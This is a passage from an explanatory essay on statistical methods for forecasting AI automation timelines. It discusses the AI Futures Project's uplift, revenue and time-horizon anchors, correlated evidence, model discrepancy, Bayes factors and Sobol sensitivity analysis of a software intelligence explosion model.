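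For the uplift anchor, they start with a simple model in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. It has three parameters, and Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months = 21 months

This gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift is a compromise between conflicting sources. METR's second trial suggests a lower limit of about 1.04, while Anthropic's staff poll gave 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, which should mean a higher figure for coding alone. According to a July note by METR (2026), if coding takes half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, researcher uplift is the square root of coding uplift. Greenblatt's 1.7 would then correspond to a coding uplift of 2.9.

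The doubling time comes from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, which reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4. Uplift minus one rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. However, the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by using the date at which a model on the trend would have been equally capable, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to 5, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

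The surveys are also hard to compare. The figure of 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the figure of 4 is a geometric mean from a different poll. Lifland and colleagues argue that staff exaggeration would not distort the growth rate much unless the exaggeration had increased over time, but it may well have. If the first survey was accurate but the true uplift at the second was 2, uplift minus one rose only fourfold. With the same correction for the trend, the doubling time would be 6.3 months and the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2028.

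Kwa's automation curve is a useful comparison because it also makes uplift minus one grow exponentially when effective compute does. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a doubling time of 5 months implies that 1/v is about 1.5, the steepest automation Kwa considered likely. At the other end of Kwa's range, uplift minus one would double every 13.6 months. The curve describes research as a whole, so it may not apply exactly to coding. The following table shows how much each input matters.

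| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift at Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 13.6 months | 20 | June 2031 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the uplift that the full AI Futures Model gives for an Automated Coder in the median case. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the full model leaves out the possibility that companies will use AI for coding tasks it does less efficiently than people. The choice changes the date by only four months, which supports the group's argument for the uplift anchor, since a forecaster can be quite wrong about the threshold without moving the date much.

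The full model needs three inputs to describe the automation of coding: current uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. With the time-horizon or revenue anchor, the modeller gets that level by extrapolating a trend. With the uplift anchor, the modeller enters the current doubling time instead, and the equations determine the level. The full model also allows growth in effective compute to change, and makes uplift rise faster than exponentially as the Automated Coder approaches.

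The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 index points, and the index was rising by 15 points a year. Tying revenue to the index instead of the date lets the forecast account for a slowdown in data centre construction or for AI that speeds up research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. Partly for this reason, its forecasters lowered their estimate of current revenue growth from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

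In log units, that adjustment subtracts between 0.4 and 0.7 from yearly growth of 2.3. Like fixing *a* at 0.5 in the revenue example, it corrects for other causes of growth by choosing a number that cannot be estimated from the revenue record.

The forecasters also had to guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $65 billion at the start of August 2026. At sixfold growth a year, it would reach roughly $600 billion in November 2027, $1 trillion in early 2028 and $10 trillion in mid-2029. A forecaster could defend any of these figures as the threshold, so the revenue anchor is consistent with a wide range of dates.

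### Weights and final forecasts

Each forecaster ran the model with each anchor separately and combined the results in a weighted mixture. All three forecasters gave uplift the most weight, because its threshold is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and measure coding ability more directly than revenue does. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post, which quoted the model's website, uplift has 49.9% of the weight in Kokotajlo's mixture. The uplift anchor alone had a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

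The forecasters then adjusted the combined results by hand. These are their final dates for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

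Kokotajlo moved the model's date forward by one month because of a comparison with *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. The scenario took 1.75 years to reach full automation of coding, so at 75% of that pace, full automation would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027.

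Lifland moved the dates later, for the same reasons as in December 2025. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030 for a slightly stronger milestone, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because the input data on compute and labour had not changed since December.

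### Objections to the anchors

A reader of the August post objected that however much AI speeds up programmers, a company can't dismiss them until AI can work without them, so evidence that AI can work independently should count for far more than evidence of speed. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding until it can do everything, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how far the transition has gone.

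The reader was only partly persuaded and suggested measuring autonomy directly, for example by checking how much coding experience staff have at small companies that successfully release software. This seems a fair criticism of the threshold. If people spend 5% of the old time supervising AI, uplift is 20, but the company may still need them. Judging by the table above, raising the threshold would delay the forecast date by months if the trend continued. The delay could be much longer if AI stalled on the last few tasks.

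Other readers doubted that revenue was a reliable measure of capability. One cited competition between sellers. Another argued that much of the AI industry's 2026 revenue came from trial projects and supplier-financed computing deals, and that revenue could keep rising while capability stayed the same. The AI Futures Project handles such problems only by adjusting the growth rate.

The time-horizon anchor has critics too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real work. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon at 80% success of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data implied. Changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of that. Even so, a model fitted to benchmark time horizons needs a separate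 term for the difference between benchmark and real tasks, and that term could change over time.

### How this differs from a formal fit

In a formal fit, each set of parameters would have to match uplift, revenue and time horizons together. Parameters that fitted uplift well but predicted only a third of actual revenue would lose probability. In the AI Futures Project's mixture, such parameters keep their full weight in the uplift part of the forecast, because the revenue record affects only the revenue part. Forecasters also set the weights by judgement, so an anchor that starts to fit badly keeps its weight until a forecaster changes that weight.

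A formal fit would still rely on guesses about thresholds. No company has built an Automated Coder, so there is no data on the revenue or uplift that would accompany one. The posterior for the threshold would be the same as the prior unless another part of the model constrained it.

A mixture does have one advantage, which is that its spread is closer to the truth if the records share errors. Suppose each of the three anchors gives the same median date, with a standard deviation of 18 months. The mixture also has a standard deviation of 18 months. A formal fit that treated the records as independent would multiply the three likelihoods, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 10 months.

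### Correlated evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave almost the same answer "independently" and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement has some value because Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The group admits that its forecasters may still have been biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing its parameters.

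The methods also share much of their evidence and modeling. All three anchors use the same simulated growth of effective compute, so if that growth is too fast, all three dates will be too early. Anthropic's data influence both the uplift and revenue anchors. The comparison with *AI 2027* includes an estimate of uplift, so it partly repeats the uplift anchor.

If n estimates have the same standard deviation σ and each pair has a correlation r, the standard deviation of their average is

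σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If three estimates each have a standard deviation of 18 months, their average has a standard deviation of 10 months when the correlation between them is 0, 15 months when it is 0.5 and 17 months when it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of such estimates is no more precise than the average of two independent ones.

Correlation also makes agreement less surprising. Two independent estimates, each with a σ of 18 months, typically differ by 25 months. At a correlation of 0.8 they typically differ by only 11 months, so the methods would often agree even when they were all wrong by more than a year.

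The same mistake can enter a formal fit through the observation models. Suppose the modeller adds two more records to the revenue example, such as token counts and business software spending, that also grow by g + a and show growth of 2.0 ± 0.2. All three depend on the same adoption growth, so a modeller who gives each record its own a wrongly treats adoption as a random error that averages out.

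| Number of records | g, with separate adoption terms | g, with one shared adoption term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 ± 0.37 | 1.23 ± 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.36 ± 0.26 | 1.24 ± 0.36 |
| 12 | 1.46 ± 0.15 | 1.25 ± 0.35 |

If each record has a separate term in the model, the estimate gets more precise and drifts upwards, because the modeller keeps counting the same burst of adoption as new evidence of capability. Putting adoption into the model once and letting every record depend on it fixes this. The same fix works for a bias that Anthropic's staff share across several polls, or for an error in an index that several records use.

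### The November filter

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) came much closer to approximate Bayesian computation. It kept the model and its parameter distributions but selected the simulations that matched METR's finding from Anthropic that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the group's most aggressive, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that speed by November.

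The selected simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 times in May made the forecast later, because this estimate implied slower growth between May and November than most of the selected simulations had.

A filter of this kind can exclude plausible simulations if its tolerance is too narrow. METR thought total acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of it, AI alone made progress between 1.24 and 2.6 times as fast. Treating that range as a 90% interval makes the likelihood at its lower end about a quarter of the likelihood near the middle. If 4% of simulations were near 1.7 and 40% were near 1.24, weighting them by likelihood would give the slower group about two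 and a half times as much posterior probability as the faster one. A strict filter at 1.7 would discard the slower group.

The group also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These are also correlated, because they depend heavily on what Anthropic measures and publishes. One extends the trend in staff's reported uplift, another the trend in Anthropic's automation index, and a third compares uplift with capability scores. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

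In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. In a formal fit, the overlap between these sources creates a risk of double counting. The report does contain new information, because METR's staff examined internal data and added their own judgement, but a modeller who has already used Anthropic's polls and index should count only what the report adds to them.

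If the model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, its equations may also be wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. If AI speeds up research through a process that the equations leave out, the selected simulations match METR's figure for the wrong reason, and February 2027 could be too early or too late.

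## Comparing what different models infer from the same data

A modeller who fits a takeoff model takes its equations as given, and a close fit does not show that they are right. Cunningham and colleagues give two equations that can match the same history exactly but disagree about whether AI can keep improving without more chips. Let C be capability, A algorithmic efficiency (S in the earlier equations) and T training compute. The usual equation is

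C = A × T

and the alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. In the alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to make use of them.

Suppose training compute (T), efficiency (A) and capability (C) all start at 1. Over three years, compute rises fourfold a year, or 64-fold in total, and capability rises 4,096-fold (64 × 64). Under the first equation, efficiency must also have risen 64-fold. Under the second, C equals T² as long as A is at least as large as T, which also gives 4,096. A modeller who calculates efficiency in the usual way, by dividing C by T, gets 64 in both cases. But if the second equation is true, this 64 is only the growth in compute, and A could be any value from 64 up.

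The equations separate when compute growth slows. In the following table, A still quadruples every year and is at least as large as T.

| Growth in training compute next year | Growth in capability if C = A × T | Growth in capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 2.25-fold |
| None | 4-fold | None |

Compute growth slows around 2030 in both Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model, so the choice would affect their forecasts even if nobody froze compute.

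It would also affect the 15% test, which assumes that better algorithms raise the capabilities index as much as extra compute does. If the second equation holds and algorithms are already plentiful, better algorithms would not raise the index at all, so no gain in research productivity would be large enough to pass the test.

### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Cunningham and colleagues chose the second equation as an extreme case. The evidence for a milder version comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible.

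"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" compares small language models trained with and without individual algorithmic innovations, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested ones together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Published estimates for innovations the paper did not test, such as better training data, bring the total to about 76. The overall efficiency gain had been estimated at about 22,000, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

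Scale may account for most of the gap. After 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If this trend is extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, switching to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, which also matters more at the largest scales, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

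The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use the same algorithms but increasing amounts of training compute. The algorithms include *mixture of experts*, a design that runs only part of the network on each token. The efficiency of these models appears to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of Transformers without mixture of experts, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. A modeller who used the 63% to estimate λ/β would credit research with a gain that came entirely from larger training runs.

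These results are good evidence that some algorithmic gains depend on scale, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and 2023 training budgets were more than a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. The two changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the fitted LSTM and Transformer slopes is 25% larger or smaller. But better-tuned LSTMs might narrow that difference, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers introduced after 2023.

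Cunningham and colleagues also reply that compute was growing throughout this period, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed chips could do the same. On this view, the history is weak evidence of what researchers could have found if they had looked for such methods.

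The historical record can't settle this, because compute grew and research favoured large scale at the same time. The small gains at 10^16 FLOP count somewhat against the reply, since academic researchers with small budgets were looking for improvements all along. But they presumably had far fewer resources than the companies that were scaling up.

The disagreement changes the calibration even without the extreme equation. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If research effort triples every year, the frontier figure gives a λ/β of 0.83 and raises the 15% threshold to 18%. The small-scale figure gives a λ/β of 0.37 and a threshold of 42%. It isn't clear which growth figure would apply to AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

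Some forecasts don't depend on whether algorithmic progress is modeled as a single rate or as gains that grow with scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a single rate to examine whether models trained on small budgets catch up with the frontier. It reports that its results would not change if the gains grew with scale in the way Gundlach and colleagues found.

### The shape of the time-horizon curve

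A simplified calculation shows why a single setting, which Kwa's note for METR calls the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, can move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Suppose the time horizon has doubled four times in two years. Three curves start and end at the same points:

| Each doubling takes | Time horizon after the first year, compared with steady doubling | Time for the next 10 doublings | Time for the next 15 doublings |
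|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13% lower | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| The same time | – | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 13% higher | 10.1 years | 20.0 years |

The curves differ by 13% halfway through the record, which could easily go unnoticed with only a few noisy benchmark results, but their forecasts for 15 doublings differ by 17 years. On the first curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

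The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential curve because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. In December 2025, Kokotajlo ran the model with an exponential curve and left the other parameters unchanged. The predicted date for the Automated Coder became 2034, five years later than before. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months that had become typical since companies scaled up reinforcement learning, the predicted date was 2030.

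Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay the same. One of them is the guessed time horizon required for an Automated Coder. If the curve reaches infinity in finite time, a horizon of a century may come only months after a horizon of one year. On an exponential curve, the two are almost seven doublings apart, so a threshold chosen for one curve may be wrong for the other.

The recent steepening of the trend is also inconclusive, because it could be the start of the climb towards infinity or the effect of a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies cannot sustain. Kokotajlo leaned towards the reinforcement learning explanation because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where there is no theoretical reason to expect an upward curve.

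Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the setting. Kwa's simpler model leaves it out, which removes the sensitivity to one curve but makes the forecast depend on another, the S-shaped automation curve.

### Changes to the model and changes in the evidence

The AI Futures Project's move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from changes to its model. With Lifland's median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group breaks down the difference of about five years as follows:

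| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates all coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input | 1 year |

The clearest effect of new data is a shift of about 0.6 years within the second row, because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old model predicted.

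The first row partly reflects the correction of a mistake. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The group had in effect set β to zero in the research growth equation without realising it. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help before it automated all coding, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate.

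The new structure also changed the takeoff forecast. In the old model, once AI had automated AI research, each doubling of its effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste were improving. The typical run therefore slows down instead of accelerating, although doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The group previously derived this rate only indirectly, and now estimates it from how quickly AI passed through the human range of ability on other tasks.

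Kokotajlo concluded that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. A posterior from either version of the model would have left out the uncertainty about how to model takeoff, because no choice of parameters in the old model could reproduce the new one.

### Why ignoring model error gives confident mistakes

Statisticians have a standard way to represent an imperfect simulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, include a term for the simulator's own error, which they demonstrate on data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In its simplest form, the equation is

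z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where z is the observation, η (eta) is the simulator's prediction, x is the set of conditions, such as the date or the amount of compute, and ε is measurement error. The new term, δ (delta), is the model discrepancy.

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied what happens when a modeller leaves δ out. Their example is a machine that converts effort into work. The simulator says that work equals effort times a constant efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a 2016 talk, O’Hagan gives these estimates of the efficiency for two ranges of effort:

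| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 measurements at high effort, the estimate is 17 standard errors from the true value. Measurement errors cancel out as data accumulate, but friction biases every result in the same direction. The fitting procedure includes that bias in its estimate of efficiency, so more data narrow the uncertainty around a wrong value.

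The two columns also show a warning sign that takeoff modellers could look for, which is a supposed constant whose estimate changes with the range of data used. If estimates of β from 2019–2023 data and 2024–2026 data differed by much more than their stated errors, the equation would probably be incomplete.

### Why adding an error term requires knowledge

Modellers usually know little about δ, so they often give it a *Gaussian process* prior centred on zero, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. In the machine example, this prior makes the posterior for the efficiency much wider and stops it from narrowing around a wrong value, but the posterior still misses 0.65.

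More data would not solve the problem. For any efficiency the modeller proposes, some curve δ accounts for the difference between the simulator's output and reality. Unlimited measurements would reveal the sum of the output and δ, but not how much each contributes. As *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) explains, the prior for δ can keep influencing the parameter estimates no matter how much data the modeller collects.

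The method predicts much better within the range of the data than outside it. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) supports this with a theoretical analysis. In O'Hagan's example, measurements at efforts up to 4 give good predictions at 1.5, and more of them make those predictions better. More measurements don't help at an effort of 6, because none of them show how large the friction is there. A forecast of fully automated research is also outside the range of the data.

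The two capability equations are even harder to tell apart. If the second is true, the first still fits perfectly while compute is growing. The estimated δ would be zero for the whole record, and the data would show no problem until compute growth slowed.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the machine's true efficiency only with a realistic prior for the discrepancy. O'Hagan's version assumes that the machine loses nothing to friction at zero effort and loses more as effort increases. An engineer would know both facts before taking any measurements.

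Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, use a different kind of knowledge to recover a parameter's physically true value, which may not be the value that fits best. For each parameter, they choose one region of the data and fix the simulator's average error there, at zero if they know nothing better. They let the error vary freely around that average. In a test on mirrors for chip-making machines, the method accurately predicted behaviour at temperatures far above those in the training data.

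The estimated efficiency depends on the choice of region. If we apply the zero-average rule to O'Hagan's machine and assume perfect measurements, using efforts from 0 to 4 gives an efficiency of 0.57. Using efforts from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.64, close to the true value. The modeller has to know that friction is small at low effort to choose the second region.

Takeoff modellers have some knowledge of this kind. For example, the AI Futures Model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and Lifland raised this to 60%. One reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Another was that companies with plentiful AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, which resembles the reply to Gundlach and colleagues. A modeller could use these reasons to set the direction of the discrepancy in a prior for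 δ, but would still have to judge the size of the correction.

### Comparing and averaging models

Modellers can compare complete models by how probable each one makes the data. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. Each probability is an average over that model's prior, so a model that spreads its predictions widely scores lower than one whose narrow prediction was correct.

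This penalty depends on how wide the modeller made the prior. Suppose that in one model the growth rate of capability is constant, and in a second it can change from year to year. The estimated change is 0 ± 0.2 in log units. If the second model's prior for the change has a standard deviation of 0.3, the Bayes factor favours the constant rate by 1.8 to 1. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 5 to 1, and with 5 it is 25 to 1. A modeller who chose a very wide prior to express ignorance would get apparently strong evidence against a change.

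A Bayes factor also compares models only on the data already collected. For example, Epoch AI's revenue records favoured a slowdown at Anthropic by 7 to 1, but the company's growth then sped up.

The two capability equations make the same prediction for a period of fourfold compute growth, so their Bayes factor is 1. A modeller who starts with equal confidence in both will therefore stay that way after seeing the data. The sensible forecast is an average of the two models, weighted by their probabilities. If compute froze for a year and algorithms improved fourfold, this forecast would give a 50% chance of fourfold growth in capability and a 50% chance of none.

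Averaging makes the uncertainty about structure visible. Kokotajlo's December 2025 runs gave 2029 with the accelerating time-horizon curve and 2034 with the exponential one. If each had a standard deviation of two years and the modeller weighted them equally, the combined forecast would have a standard deviation of

√(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2 years

The 2.5 is each forecast's distance from the average of the forecasts. *Simultaneous Identification of Models and Parameters of Scientific Simulators* (Schröder and Macke, 2024) calls the uncertainty within one model *local* and the combined uncertainty *global*.

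According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model with recent data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and GATE gives 2034. Kwa's model gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. These dates are fairly close, even though the milestones differ. But all three models multiply algorithmic efficiency by compute, as the AI Futures Model does, so an average of the four would give no weight to the alternative capability equation. Their agreement is also no evidence that algorithms work independently of scale, because every one of these models assumes it.

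### Fitting several structures at once

Schröder and Macke extend neural posterior estimation to the choice of model, so the modeller doesn't have to write each model separately. The modeller lists possible components, and the computer assembles many models from them. The network then estimates which combinations of components and which parameter values are consistent with the real data. The prior can favour combinations with fewer components.

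In one test, the network was trained on 500,000 simulations, and two components with the same effect were deliberately included. The network's posterior showed that more of one could make up for less of the other. A search for a single best model would not have shown this trade-off.

For a takeoff model, the list might contain the two capability equations, the three time-horizon curves in the table above and two ways of combining labour with compute, which together give 12 structures. The network might show that no record distinguishes the capability equations, and that the evidence for a time-horizon curve depends on how labour and compute are combined. This is feasible for Kwa's model, but half a million runs of GATE would take far more computation.

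### Detailed models and simple ones

Kwa argues that models with many parameters are more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. The *AI 2027* model supports the last point, since its modellers did not notice at first that it left out diminishing returns. A simple model can also test a complicated one. Kwa infers from the smaller model that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification.

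That check is a better test of when AI automates research than of how fast progress is afterward. Kwa's model rules out complete automation and has no separate term for research taste, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve for coding would level off at 105% by default, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but a ceiling of exactly 100% is also an assumption. Leaving a process out of a model fixes its effect at zero with no uncertainty, which can make a simple model's forecast too narrow.

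Kwa accepts that detail can make a model more accurate and that some detail is necessary because the world is complicated. The AI Futures Project says a quantitative model also shows which arguments matter most and makes new data easier to incorporate. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage can change the model's compute series and see the effect, but can't do this with a trend line drawn through past time horizons.

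Adding detail to a model is most useful when there are data to test that detail specifically. Adding experiment compute moved the AI Futures Project's forecast by about a year, and companies could publish figures that would test that part of the model. Research taste adds about six parameters, which the group has to estimate largely by analogy with other skills. Fitting them to revenue or time horizons would mostly leave them close to their prior estimates, so a modeller could run the model with and without the research-taste component and report both forecasts.

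## Deciding which measurement to obtain next

A modeller with the money for one more study, or the chance to ask a company for one more figure, should choose whichever would narrow the forecast most. That depends on how uncertain each input is and how strongly the forecast responds to it. The *first-order Sobol index* combines the two. It is the share of the forecast's variance that the modeller could expect to remove by learning one input exactly while the others stay uncertain:

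S_i = 1 − E[Var(Y | x_i)] / Var(Y)

Y is the forecast and x_i is the input. Var(Y) is the forecast's current variance, Var(Y | x_i) is the variance left after learning x_i, and E is the average over the possible values of x_i.

For a yes-or-no question, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a probability of p gives a variance of p(1 − p). If the current probability is 50%, the variance is 0.25. Suppose a study will either raise the probability to 80% or lower it to 20%. The variance will be 0.16 in both cases, so the index is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%. A study that could only move the probability to 55% or 45% has an index of 1%.

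Tadepalli calculates these indices for the question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, a scenario the paper calls a software intelligence explosion.

### Two conditions for self-sustaining progress

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The usual research growth equation combines them, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

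Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. With Tadepalli's default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ = 0.61), the model gives these levels of research effort, measured in researchers:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips do the work of 1,000 researchers | Chips do the work of 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 428 | 546 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 6,820 |

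Making AI ten times as efficient raises research effort by only 27% if people still have to do half of the tasks. Raising the automated share to 90% without an efficiency gain multiplies effort by 2.6. Further automation would then add almost nothing, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks, and total effort can't exceed 1,100 without an efficiency gain. Both improvements together multiply effort by 16.

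Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The exponents λ and β come from the research growth equation. When the underlying technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives the *efficiency returns* and the *capability returns*, and both must exceed one. As with λ/β, a period of steady growth reveals them as ratios of growth rates:

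efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of the human share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

### From time horizons to an automated share

Tadepalli infers how fast the human share shrinks from METR's time horizons. The model ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The human share is then the share of research hours that goes into tasks longer than the horizon. For long tasks, Tadepalli assumes that this share follows a *Pareto tail*, which means that it falls as a power of the horizon h:

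human share = constant × h^(−k)

Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining human work. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the METR data used for the estimate. A four-hour horizon would leave 74% of the work to people, an eight-hour horizon about 30% and a 16-hour horizon about 12%. Real research surely has a different mix of tasks, but the capability condition depends only on how fast the share left to people shrinks.

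Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't repeat. The calculation therefore counts only the growth that came from better software.

The value of k is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks down to one hour lowers k to 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Tasks from METR's 2025 trial with software developers give a k of 1.87, or 73% per doubling. Newer models may not provide better data, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

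### The inputs and the results

The growth rates in this table are in log units per year. A rate of 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or 2.5, every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 0.42 to 2.02 (1.5- to 7.5-fold) | 45% |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64 to 1.15 (1.9- to 3.2-fold) | 11% |
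| Tail index k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57 to 2.36 (4.8- to 10.6-fold) | 0% |

The baseline values give

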